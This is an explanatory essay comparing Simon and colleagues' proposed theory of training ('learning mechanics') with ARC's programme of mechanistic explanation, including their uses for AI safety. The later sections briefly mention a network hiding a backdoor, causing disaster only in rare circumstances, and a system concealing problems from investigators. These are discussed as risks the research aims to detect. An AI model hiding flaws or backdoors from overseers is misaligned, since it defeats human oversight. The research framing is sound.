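Simon and colleagues take their standard of explanation from physics. They argue that a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging, and that it should predict coarse statistics of training, representations and performance precisely enough for experiments to test. A worst-case bound may be correct but give little information about typical behavior. They prefer average-case predictions, partly because deep networks perform better than classical guarantees can explain.

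By their criteria, a mature theory should start from first principles, make quantitative predictions, and describe training, representations and final weights together. It should also be simple enough to give insight, useful in practice, and explicit about where it fails. Current results meet only some of these criteria. The Neural Feature Ansatz, for example, often predicts well but lacks a first-principles derivation for general nonlinear networks.

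Simon and colleagues also answer several objections:

- **Decades of work have not produced a theory.** They reply that modern networks offer new phenomena and fast experiments, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.
- **Large language models are too complicated.** They expect theories of individual components to be useful first, as the rules for transferring learning rates between widths already are. This is a good reason to value such work, but it does not show that the pieces will combine into a single theory.
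- **Only high-level behaviour matters.** They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and expect to need all three.
- **The real need is a theory of data.** They agree that one is necessary, but say that a theory of how networks learn from data is necessary too.
- **AI will understand itself first.** They expect the main advances to come from people working with AI, and argue that human oversight requires a theory that people can understand. The second argument holds even if AI does most of the research.

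### Does an accurate prediction explain?

Running a network on many random inputs predicts its accuracy well but doesn't explain it, so neither ARC nor Simon and colleagues accept prediction alone as an explanation. ARC requires the prediction to follow from the network's structure, while Simon and colleagues require it to follow from simple principles of training.

ARC and Simon et al. differ most over how large and how readable an explanation should be. ARC allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it. Simon et al. reject a theory that describes everything, comparing it to a map as large as the world. An unreadable explanation might still be what one needs to estimate the chance of a rare failure, but a few general principles would be more useful for deciding how to train the next network.

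The programmes also differ in whether they explain a finished network or its training. A compact proof certifies one set of weights, but it doesn't show why training produced an attention head that attends more to larger numbers. Most theories of wide networks fix the input and average over random weights, whereas Wu and colleagues average over the inputs to a network with fixed weights. A theory of typical networks can therefore miss a rare flaw in a particular one, and a full account of one network may not predict what another will learn.

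Simon and colleagues expect the mechanisms inside networks to make most sense in light of training, much as biologists understand organisms in light of evolution. Work on modular addition partly supports this, since theories of margins and gradient flow now help explain the Fourier features that researchers first found by inspecting trained weights. ARC also wants to use the training history, but to explain one particular network. It would build the explanation alongside the network's training, to account for how training selected the weights, including any hidden backdoor.

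### Criticism and uses in safety

ARC's main motivation is that a network might behave well on every training example but cause a disaster in rare circumstances. Ordinary training cannot penalise an event that never occurs in its samples, but training on a mechanistic estimate might be able to. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used mechanistic estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

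In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director, Christiano (2026), says that the programme rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

One commenter on Christiano's essay objects that alignment with human intentions depends on what people meant, the context and the consequences, as well as on a network's computation, so even a complete mechanistic explanation would not reveal which details matter. Christiano's answers to another reader address part of this. An explanation of a chess program would never include the statement that the program was not trying to win, but the estimated probability of winning would fall in games where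 it was not. Similarly, one could ask how likely it is that an investigation would find something badly wrong. He concedes that this fails if the system could also hide the problem from investigators. People would still have to choose the right question, which is much of the commenter's point.

Another difficulty is that a language model can learn facts about the world that no analysis of its weights can explain, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Christiano proposes learning simple hypotheses about the data and explaining the network's computation given those hypotheses. He lists separating the hypotheses from the explanation of the computation among the goals that ARC has yet to achieve, and Wu and colleagues also call the extension to real data a key challenge.

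Simon and colleagues promise less for safety, but their contribution does not require explaining every weight. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions in activation space, or that each feature matters for only a few inputs. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold and give regulators clearer terms for describing AI systems. But predictions of average behaviour would not rule out the rare failures that concern ARC.
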